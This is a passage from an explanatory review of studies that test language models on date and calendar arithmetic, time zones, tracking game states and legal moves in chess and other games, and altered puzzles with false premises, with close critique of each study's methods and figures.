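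CivilTime-Bench tested open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and two small, cheap commercial models, rather than the most capable models. Each model ran once per condition and could produce at most 128 output tokens, enough for a few sentences of working. After fine-tuning, the limit was usually 50. A reasoning model allowed longer working might do far better. The other date tests are older or also use small models, so they also provide no failure rate for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

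### Converting between calendars

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested larger models on a harder task. Each question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for a nearby date, or the date of a festival up to five years away, in another. One of the two is always the Gregorian calendar, the international standard, and the other is the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian or Shaka (Indian) calendar. The researchers set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 and generated 1,780 questions for each of these 21 dates.

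Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 34.5 per cent. They typically wrote 150 to 300 tokens per question, so they were not simply guessing a date. The average may overstate their ability, because half of the question templates ask for a yes or no and the correct answer is always "yes", so a model could get these right by agreeing with everything. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 37 points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date, while GPT-4o scored only 3 points higher.

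Accuracy was better for past dates and fell sharply for future ones, as expected if the models relied on recall. Many web texts give the date of a past Chinese New Year in both calendars, but few do so for 2055. A fixed conversion rule would work as well for 2055 as for 1985.

Another possible explanation is that a model remembers one matching pair of dates and counts from there, so a more distant target takes more steps and gives more chances of a mistake. But 1960 would then be about as hard as the 2050s unless the model remembered many more pairs from the past, so some recall seems to be involved either way. The Chinese calendar also follows the actual phases of the moon, so even a careful person would look up a future date in a table instead of calculating it.

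Two other results in SPAN also support the recall explanation, but more weakly. Four of the six models did better on festivals than on arbitrary dates, by 2.87 to 12.60 points, and Miao and colleagues suggest this is because festival dates are common in training text. All six did better when the starting date was Gregorian, by 3.97 to 17.49 points. The researchers suggest that training text explains this too, but those questions are also easier to calculate. Counting ten days ahead requires knowing the month lengths, which are more familiar in the Gregorian calendar than in the Hebrew one.

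The reasoning model o1 reached 59.29 per cent, so more reasoning helped but left many errors. When GPT-4o could write code that called a calendar converter, it reached 95.31 per cent. It could evidently turn nearly all the questions into correct code, so its errors without the converter came mostly from the calendar conversion.

### Does splitting a date into tokens cause errors?

Models might also go wrong before they start calculating, because of how their text is cut into tokens. A date written as 20250312 can reach a model as "202", "503" and "12", with the year split between two tokens. In *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025), the researchers proposed that such splits make dates harder to work with. They measured the damage with a fragmentation ratio,

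F = 0.10s + 0.10d + 0.05(N − N₀) + 0.30θ.

Here s is 1 if the tokens break up the year, month or day, and d is 1 if they lose separators such as slashes. N is the number of tokens, and N₀ is the number in an ideal split. The last term, θ, measures how much the actual tokens differ from the ideal ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into "102", "716" and "06". The number of tokens is ideal, but none matches "10", "27" or "1606", so F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

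Accuracy tended to be lower when fragmentation was higher. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across date formats (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none). GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2 per cent on dates written as day/month/year and 61.2 per cent on dates in the same order without separators.

But formats without separators are also rarer and harder for people to read, and the models differed in size as well as in how they split dates. A direct test would train models that differ only in how they split text, which the researchers did not do.

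Some of the researchers' results suggest that models can reassemble a date that has been split into pieces. The researchers examined the internal activity of four Qwen models to find the earliest layer at which it revealed whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates before 2010, that layer was halfway through the smallest model but within the first seventh of the largest. The layers were exactly the same for future dates. Yet the models in the accuracy tests did worse on future dates. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 70.5 per cent on dates from 2010 to 2025 but 58.2 per cent on later ones. Trouble reassembling dates therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop for future dates.

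A later study by the same three researchers and a fourth supported the hypothesis in some languages but not in others. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages. In date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Hausa makes up a tiny share of web text, and a model may split even the name of a month, so "Oktoba" becomes "O", "kt" and "oba". The researchers suspect that models were trained on enough split-up English dates to learn to reassemble them.

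In English, German and Chinese, accuracy correlated more strongly with how neatly a model's internal representations placed the years in order along a line. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, and some of the scores are strange. GPT-4o did worse in English (54.3 per cent) than in Arabic (71.3 per cent), and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 did much worse than the 4-billion one. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought, and another language model marked the answers. Tokenization is unlikely to be the main cause of errors, at least for English dates.

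### Separating the sources of error

A model can get a date wrong because it doesn't know a rule, miscalculates, misreads the question, or starts from the wrong day. A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these happened, but changing the question can help identify the cause.

| Source of error | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rule | Treating 2100 as a leap year | Ask about the rule by itself, then state it in the question |
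| Miscalculation | Moving Saturday forward by three days instead of two | Use a question that needs no calendar rules |
| Misreading | Taking 3/4/2027 as 4 March when it means 3 April | Write the month as a word |
| Wrong current date | Counting "100 days from today" from a day in 2025 | Put today's date in the question |

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight open models on time zones. The researchers gave each model the time in one city and asked for either the time there some hours later or the current time in another city. Llama 3 70B was almost always right about the later time in the same city, but it was right about the time in another city only 56.1 per cent of the time.

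The models generally gave the correct time zones when the researchers asked about them directly. Stating the zones in the question raised scores, but mostly for cities whose zones the models could already give correctly. The models often failed to use information they had, as in many of the car-wash answers.

Language models can make mistakes even when counting days of the week. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", covering every weekday and every interval from one to seven days. It scored only the weekday each model rated most likely as the next word. A Llama model was right 86 per cent of the time, a Qwen model 77 per cent and a Mistral model 59 per cent. The prompts don't require remembering months or leap years, so these errors look like failures of calculation within a single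 forward pass.

In their simplest questions, Holtermann and colleagues told the models the time in a city and then asked what time it was in that same city. Several models did worse on this than on adding hours. They often misread the question and answered a harder one, for instance by listing the time in other zones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this worse for Llama 2 70B, which got stuck in its own explanations.

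### Not knowing today's date

CivilTime-Bench and SPAN state the starting date wherever a question needs one, so they can't detect when a model gets today's date wrong. A language model has no clock, so unless the product supplies the date, the model can only infer it from its training.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that small open models can hold two different ideas of the current year. One is the year a model gives when asked. The other is implied by its grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model expects "was", and for a year far enough ahead it expects "is" or "will". The first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones is the model's implied current year. In 13 models without instruction training, it was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

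The implied year came from the bulk of the training text and hardly changed afterwards. The stated year settled only when the models were trained to follow instructions. Before then, the OLMo 2 models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training. Afterwards, the answer was consistently 2023.

Telling a model the date fixes only part of the problem. When the prompt specified a different current year, the models stated that year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but their implied year matched it in only 1.7 per cent. Training on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

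The study shows that a model can state the right year while its verb tenses still reflect an earlier one. A similar mismatch may have occurred in January 2026, when Google's AI Overview correctly gave the current year as 2026 but placed 2027 two years away. The study can't confirm this, because it tested verb tenses in small models and did not ask them to count years.

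## Tests of following a game and listing its legal moves

A date question usually needs one calculation, but a model following a game has to apply the rules at every move, starting from the position it worked out for the previous one. The answers are just as easy to check, because an ordinary program can work out every position and every legal move.

### Games written as logic

General Game Playing is a field in which programs must play an unfamiliar game as soon as they receive its rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used the field's methods to test four models on 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The rules were written in the Game Description Language, which describes a position as a set of facts and a game as rules for deriving new facts. In tic-tac-toe,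 for example, a rule derives a completed column from three facts about individual squares.

In the language, unlike in an ordinary rulebook, the position after each move contains only the facts that some rule produces. Even a piece that nobody touched stays on the board only if a rule carries it over.

The models had four tasks:

- produce the next state, given the current state and the players' moves
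- list every legal action in a given state
- work out the state after several given moves from the start of the game
- make up a legal sequence of several moves and give the resulting state

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The Jaccard index measures overlap by dividing the number of items that the answer and the answer key share by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Strict accuracy counts only answers that match the key exactly. An empty tic-tac-toe board has nine legal moves, so a model that lists eight of them scores 8/9 (0.89) on the Jaccard index and 0 on strict accuracy. A model that lists all nine and adds an impossible tenth scores 9/10 (0.90) on the Jaccard index and also 0 on strict accuracy.

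A high overlap means little when most of the state stays the same. Suppose a chess state had one fact for each of the 64 squares. An ordinary move changes two of them, so a model that copied the old position would share 62 facts with the correct answer, out of 66 different facts across the two, for an overlap of 0.94. Llama 3.3 70B had an overlap of 0.973 on the next state in chess but got only 15 per cent of the states exactly right.

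The table gives strict accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 35 games. The last two tasks used five moves.

| Model | Next state | All legal actions | State after given moves | Own moves and resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 71.1 | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

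Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model from 2025, did best on all four tasks. Its lower score over five moves, 73.4 per cent, is roughly consistent with small errors adding up. A model that got each step right 95.6 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right about 80 per cent of the time (0.956^5 ≈ 0.80). Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to derive the starting position from the rules.

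Some of the remaining shortfall comes from punctuation. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30 per cent of the five-move states right, while the cheaper Flash version got all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap on this game was also 0.30, so every wrong answer scored zero. An answer with one misplaced piece would still have earned most of the overlap score, but the marking program gives zero to answers it can't read. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the low score to the game's complex interactions, but they also report that the model kept making syntax errors in this game even though it had identified all the relevant facts.

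Other errors came from expectations about how games normally work. The rules of a trading game called farmers left out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys a different kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes. During the test, however, the Gemini models applied the missing rules without saying so, which made their answers wrong. In two versions of checkers, the rules carry over only the black squares after the first move, but the models often kept the white ones as well. They also proposed diagonal moves in battlebrushes, where pieces can move only up, down, left or right.

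The researchers replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" and repeated the five-move task to test how much the models relied on familiar words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict accuracy fell from 73.4 per cent to 64.3 with random strings, 58.3 with placeholders such as "term1", and 52.3 with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". The researchers suspect that the dictionary words' usual meanings confused the models. They call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro's overlap scores but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose strict accuracy fell from 38.9 per cent to between 1.4 and 8.3.

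The stronger models could evidently follow rules they were unlikely to have memorised, but meaningful names helped them, especially over longer sequences. Replacing those names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 points after ten.

### Why a full list is harder than one move

In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85 per cent of next states exactly right, but only 15 per cent of its lists of legal moves were complete and free of errors. The lists were mostly correct, though, with an average overlap of 0.78.

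Świechowski and colleagues suggest that a state forms one coherent concept, however many facts it contains, while each legal action is a separate concept. Listing the legal moves also takes more searching than applying a given move, because the model has to consider every piece and every direction instead of changing only the few facts that depend on that move. As in Gasarch's digit puzzle, nothing in a partial list shows that a case is missing.

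Small error rates matter more in a long list. If a model judged each of 30 legal moves correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, it would produce the complete list only 74 per cent of the time. Each judgement is harder in chess because a player may not leave their own king under attack. Listing the legal moves therefore involves imagining the position after many candidate moves and checking whether the king would be under attack.

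A player needs only one legal move at a time, so a model that can't list every legal move in a position may still play whole games legally. The same model can therefore do much worse on a test of listing moves than on a test of play.

### Small boards

Tic-tac-toe has much less to keep track of than chess. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the best next move in 412 computer-generated positions from four versions of the game. The first is the ordinary game, and the second uses two grids that share a column. In the third, players put stickers on the corners of two adjoining cubes and try to get four on the same plane. In the fourth, they place stones on a five-by-five grid of points and try to form a small square, upright or tilted. In every position, the player can win at once, has to block an immediate win, or can create a fork.

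The researchers compared the results with scores on two mathematics tests: MATH 500, which has school-level problems, and AIME 2024, a competition for strong students. The scores are in per cent.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| Two grids | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Two cubes | 52.2 | 58.9 |
| Squares | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| MATH 500 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

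o3-mini had the same score on ordinary tic-tac-toe as on AIME. Across the other models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the game scores averaged 41 points below MATH 500 and 5 below AIME. On the ordinary game, though, these models did 8.6 points better than on AIME. The unfamiliar versions pulled the average down.

The two larger models answered each question only once, and each game had only about 100 questions, so their scores could easily be eight points too high or too low. Some errors may also come from the questions themselves. The models received the boards as lettered points in text, which makes the cubes much harder to picture than in a drawing. The phrase "on the same plane" is ambiguous, since a cube's corners lie on six diagonal planes as well as six faces. In the fork questions, only moves that create a fork at once count as correct, so a slower forced win would be marked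 wrong. Even so, the results are good evidence that skill at competition mathematics does not automatically carry over to games on small boards.

A wrong move might come from losing track of the position or from judging it badly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to turn each chain of thought into a search tree, a diagram of the moves the model considered, the replies it expected and so on.

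The models' average search depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated four to six for human players. The methods differed because the earlier study had to infer people's search trees from their moves, while the models' trees came from what they wrote.

The researchers then tested whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the choice of move. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5 points but drops to 1 after the opponent's best reply, while move B leads to a position that stays at 3. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, and a short-sighted player picks A. For every model in this part of the study, the short-sighted rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule. When the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

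The short-sighted rule does account for threats, since its scoring counts lines of three that an opponent could complete. But when Chen and colleagues also removed selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning, the choice of move again depended mostly on the shallow parts, which means the models wrote down possible future moves but made little use of them.

GPT-OSS 120B won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights and training. Across the models, considering more candidate moves predicted a higher win rate. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of candidates.

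### Chess

A conventional chess program stores the board explicitly, so its designers can assume that the position stays consistent. The review *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a language model offers no such guarantee, so researchers have to establish whether it can track the position before they judge its strategy.

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The model had three commands: show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. It lost after three invalid attempts in a row or ten rounds of conversation without moving.

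Models without reasoning training lost 71.9 per cent of their games through such failures and won 0.7 per cent. Reasoning models lost 24.4 per cent this way and won 45.4 per cent. Only o3, at medium effort, won every game. These averages leave out more than ten models that scored nothing. The researchers logged illegal moves and invalid commands separately, but their main results combine them, so the 71.9 per cent is not a rate of illegal chess moves.

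The interface caused some of the trouble. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3 per cent in the standard set-up, with a draw counting as half a win. It scored 96.7 per cent when the prompt contained the board and the legal moves and the only command was to make a move. The list of legal moves can't explain the whole gain, because o4-mini's score also rose, to 86.7 per cent, when the researchers removed the list.

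A model can also play legally but very badly. Against an opponent that moved at random, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, a model without reasoning training, lost no games through invalid replies but drew 96.7 per cent of its games, mostly by reaching the limit of 100 moves a side. It could not checkmate the opponent even though it could ask for a legal move at any time.

ChessBench, a separate benchmark, scores legality on its own under the name coherence. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July, gives the formula

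coherence = m × g,

where m is the share of moves that are legal and g is the share of games without a single illegal move. A model with 99.5 per cent legal moves and 90 per cent clean games would score 0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.90. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 (0.890), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.810), Claude Fable 5 (0.764) and o3 (0.716). Since m can't exceed 1, g must be at least as large as the product, so at most 8.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move.

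The benchmark's own ratings don't fit well with the summary's explanation that the models play weakly because they lose track of the board. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91 per cent. GPT-5.4 was the most coherent model but was rated only 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rating, 1149, even though up to 19 per cent of its games may have contained an illegal move.

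Newer models appear in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with results up to November 2026. It gives each model the current board and the earlier moves at every turn, and reports how often the model's first move attempt is legal. The last column of the table extends that rate to a game in which the model makes 40 moves, assuming its errors are independent.

| Model and setting | Games | Legal at first attempt (%) | Games with at least one illegal attempt (%) |
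|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 13 | 99.8 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 61 | 99.5 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 11 | 98.2 | 52 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 22 | 100.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, no thinking | 54 | 91.2 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 118 | 99.6 | 15 |

The leading models now make very few illegal moves, but a full game may still include one. Several of these samples are small. GPT-5's perfect record over 22 games does not show that it is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, which played nearly three times as many games and often faced stronger opponents.

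The summary of ChessBench concludes that the problem is architectural. The two GPT-5 results make that doubtful, since the same model went from 91.2 to 100 per cent when it could reason before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is even stronger evidence against it. That model dates from 2023 and has no reasoning training, yet it made legal moves almost as consistently as the best models of 2026. The chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.8 per cent on the same leaderboard. That gap is more likely to come from differences in training or in the prompt than from a limit on what such models can compute.

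The strength ratings vary much more than the shares of legal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is rated 1149 on ChessBench and between 2037 and 2178 on the Lichess leaderboard, depending on its reasoning effort. Doroshenko reports that it was rated 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard in April 2026, ahead of the previous leader, GPT-5, at 1087. Each benchmark has its own rating scale, prompts and opponents, so a rating means little without the name of the test.

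### Taking the board away

Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested how well models play when they have to track the board themselves. They chose 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side can force checkmate. Twelve models tried each endgame three times in each of two settings. In the "sighted" setting, the model received the board and the legal moves after every turn and could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board. In the "restricted" setting, it received the board only once, at the start, and then only the moves and captures.

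On average, the models won 4.15 per cent of attempts in the sighted setting and 1.82 per cent in the restricted one. Losses through invalid moves or missing commands rose from 2.7 to 27.6 per cent. The models may have lost track of the pieces when they could not see them.

But the restricted setting also had a different prompt, so the researchers ran another experiment that kept the sighted prompt and removed only the updated board and the commands for inspecting it. They tested the two strongest models, each on positions it had already solved in the sighted setting.

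| Model | Full help (% won) | Same prompt, no board or inspection commands (% won) | Restricted setting (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 |

Removing the board lowered GPT-5.5's score by less than two points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than seven. Most of the original drop must have come from the prompt and the feedback. These two models could follow the position from the moves alone, at least in endgames that end within a few moves.

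The weaker models may have lost track of the board, but the timing of their errors casts doubt on this. In failed restricted games, rejected moves made up 29.1 per cent of all commands in the first quarter and 33.1 per cent in the last. If the models had gradually forgotten the position, the share should have risen more. The rise may be small partly because a game ended after more than three illegal moves in a row, so models that went wrong at the start filled short games with rejected moves.

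Even when the models could see the board, their results were inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the 119 endgames at least once in three attempts, but only 7 in all three. In this setting, the models opened with the chess engine's preferred move in 26.1 per cent of attempts, but won only 13.9 per cent of the games they began that way. Most of these defeats came from being outplayed rather than from breaking the rules.

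### Repeating a rejected move

Programs that let a language model play a game usually add a rejected move and an error message to the text and ask for another move. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured whether this record makes the model less likely to try the same move again. The study used Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and eight small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It defines the corrective gain as

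G = log P(move before the record) − log P(move after the record),

so G is positive when the feedback works and negative when it backfires.

For a fixed set of failed moves, G averaged −1.38 per token, which corresponds to a roughly fourfold increase in each token's probability. When the program always took the most likely token, the models produced the failed move in 23 per cent of cases after the record of it was added to the text, up from 12 per cent before. The effect was clear for illegal moves, but too small to distinguish from zero for legal moves that lost the game. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Move received", almost all of the increase remained. Having the move in the text made the models more likely to produce it, and telling them it had failed did little to counteract this.

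However, the models would not have chosen most of these failed moves themselves. When Gumaan tested moves that a model was already likely to choose, the record reduced repetition from 66 to 32 per cent. The models also differed, and Llama 3.2 1B became less likely to repeat even the fixed moves.

Telling the models not to repeat themselves made no difference. In complete games, which two of the models played, 72 per cent of failed moves repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again raised this to 94 per cent, because a model that always picks its most likely answer gives the same answer to the same text. Blocking the failed moves nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the models chose other illegal moves instead, so the share of illegal moves fell only from 81 to 79 per cent.

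These models are far smaller than those behind the main chat products. In Chai and colleagues' Chinese chess tests, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all recovered from at least 88 per cent of their rejected moves. But two other large models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, recovered from fewer than 5 per cent when they were not shown the board.

### Lost board, wrong rule or wrong format

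A program can easily detect an illegal move, but the cause of the error is hard to identify. The model may have tracked the position incorrectly, applied a rule wrongly to the right position, or written a legal move in a form the program rejects. The cause determines whether more thinking, a clearer prompt or a better parser would help.

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, separated format errors from illegal actions in a strategy game in which each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Fifteen models played 54 matches and took 5,258 actions. A model could try again if its reply did not follow the required format, but the program silently discarded illegal actions. About 58 per cent of the illegal actions involved hidden squares or an outdated view of the game, such as an order to a unit the enemy had already destroyed.

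Ricci treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model maintains its estimate of the game state. That is reasonable for hidden squares but less so for destroyed units, because the models received a fresh view of the board and a list of the units they had just lost every turn. A model that gives orders to a destroyed unit has failed to use information in its prompt, much like the models that could state a city's time zone but did not apply it.

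In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, the model sees the whole position and moves only once, so its illegal moves can't come from forgetting. A piece must reach the finish by an exact roll. *LUDOBENCH* reports that Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in only 4 per cent of all situations but in 43 per cent of those where the roll would take a piece past the finish. This difference is good evidence that the model has trouble with the exact-roll rule.

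Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, also gave models a full position and asked for a single move. Illegal moves became much more common as the positions became less like those in recorded games, and the least similar positions had pieces placed at random. The same rules apply to every position, so the models must have relied partly on familiar patterns. They may have misapplied the rules or misread the written board, and the share of illegal moves alone can't show which.

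Models' comments on a position can reveal more than their moves. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) checked factual claims in chess commentary and found that open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly described the current board correctly, but when they discussed a possible continuation without tools, the position became inconsistent after several moves. Similarly, in the Chinese chess results, 32.3 per cent of the sequences that models tried out on a copy of the board stopped at an illegal move.

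A model can also make legal moves without tracking the board accurately. In the General Game Playing study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to make up five chess moves and give the final position. Any sequence with an illegal move scored zero on overlap, and the model's average overlap was 0.915, so at least 91.5 per cent of its sequences were entirely legal. Yet it gave the final position exactly right only 10 per cent of the time. Familiar opening moves are probably legal even if the model has some details of the position wrong, so testers have to ask for the position to check whether the model has tracked it correctly.

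## Experiments with altered puzzles and false premises

Familiar wording can hide a model's mistakes in ordinary questions, just as familiar opening moves can hide its mistakes about a chessboard. A model may answer a well-known puzzle instead of the similar question it was asked. It may also answer a question that has no valid answer, such as which weekday 30 February falls on. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this kind of error as answering a misread version of what the user asked. To find out why models do this, researchers slightly alter a valid question and compare the answers to the two versions.

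### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known logic puzzles just enough to make each answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

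Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. The difference between any two counts therefore either stays the same or changes by 3, so its remainder after division by 3 never changes. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3, so the chameleons can never all be one colour.

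The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it repeated the argument about remainders and never mentioned the pairing. It found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon ending and concluded that such an ending was possible, which doesn't follow. Gemini 1.5 Pro also worked through the remainders and got the answer wrong.

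In another puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. After all 100 people have passed, 10 lockers are open. The easy version stops after the second person, when 50 are open, but Gemini still answered 10.

A third example is the Linda problem from psychology. It describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. "Bank teller" is correct, because adding a condition can't make something more likely. The easy version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 wrongly chose "bank teller" and explained the classic problem.

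Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the easy versions, changing the setting but not the logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original (97) | Easy (97) | Original (64) | Easy (64) | Easy, reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
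| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, all ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals, by between 13.4 points for o3 and 61.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reworded questions keep the logic of the easy versions but change the setting, so that the two equal groups that can pair off are football fans instead of chameleons. All nine models that answered the reworded questions did better on them than on the easy versions, by 5 to 19 points. Some of the failures must therefore have come from wording that resembled the original puzzle, rather than from an inability to follow the logic.

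The size of the effect is less certain, because the way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates it. The people who wrote the easy versions had to check that large models still got them wrong, and try another edit if the models got them right, which lowers the scores on those versions. Two models, o1 and a Gemini Flash model, wrote the reworded versions. The researchers kept a reworded question only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which raises the scores on the reworded versions.

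o3 did not drop at all on the smaller set, where it scored 73 per cent on the originals and 75 on the easy versions. That does not contradict its drop on the full set, because the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 6 of the 97 originals wrong but about 18 of the 64. The smaller set asks for a number or a category where the full set sometimes asks for a strategy, which may account for some of this.

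The written solutions are more direct evidence of memorization. Four people checked them for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers to the easy versions, 30 contained such material and 20 were nearly identical to the original solution. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained such material and 22 were nearly identical. The filters made such cases more common in the test, but the models still produced them by reusing a memorized solution where it didn't belong.

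### Alice's brothers and sisters

The wording of a question can matter even when no famous puzzle is involved. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tell the model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and ask how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is her brother's sister too. They changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times.

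In 60 attempts at each, GPT-4 answered one version of the question correctly almost every time and another almost never. The gap remained whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or allowed only a number. Someone who tested only one version could have concluded that GPT-4 had mastered the question or that it couldn't answer it, depending on the version.

To check whether the errors had a simpler cause, the researchers asked control questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, one more than the number of Alice's sisters. Models answered the controls correctly whatever the numbers, so they could read the description, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one. They had trouble only when they had to count from the brother's perspective.

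Reasoning models did better on average, but the results of DeepSeek R1, o1-mini and o3-mini still varied strongly between versions that differed only in the numbers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show how often current models make such errors.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B went from almost no correct answers to strong results after training on questions of this kind. Its earlier failures were therefore probably not due to a limit of the architecture, although it may have learned only to add one to the number of sisters. Asking how many sisters Alice's sister has would help test this, because the answer is the number of Alice's sisters with nothing added. Nezhurina and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen the questions before. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions published before and after the model's release, and took the difference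 as a sign that the earlier versions had leaked into its training data.

### Impossible chess

The journalist Kelsey Piper's private test uses a false premise that takes a small search to detect. Piper posted a complicated chess position with the words "mate in one", meaning that one move would give checkmate, although no such move existed. According to *Question the Premise* (2025), the first model to pass was o4-mini-high, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, in April 2025. Piper designed the test believing that an AI that can't question its premises "will always be limited".

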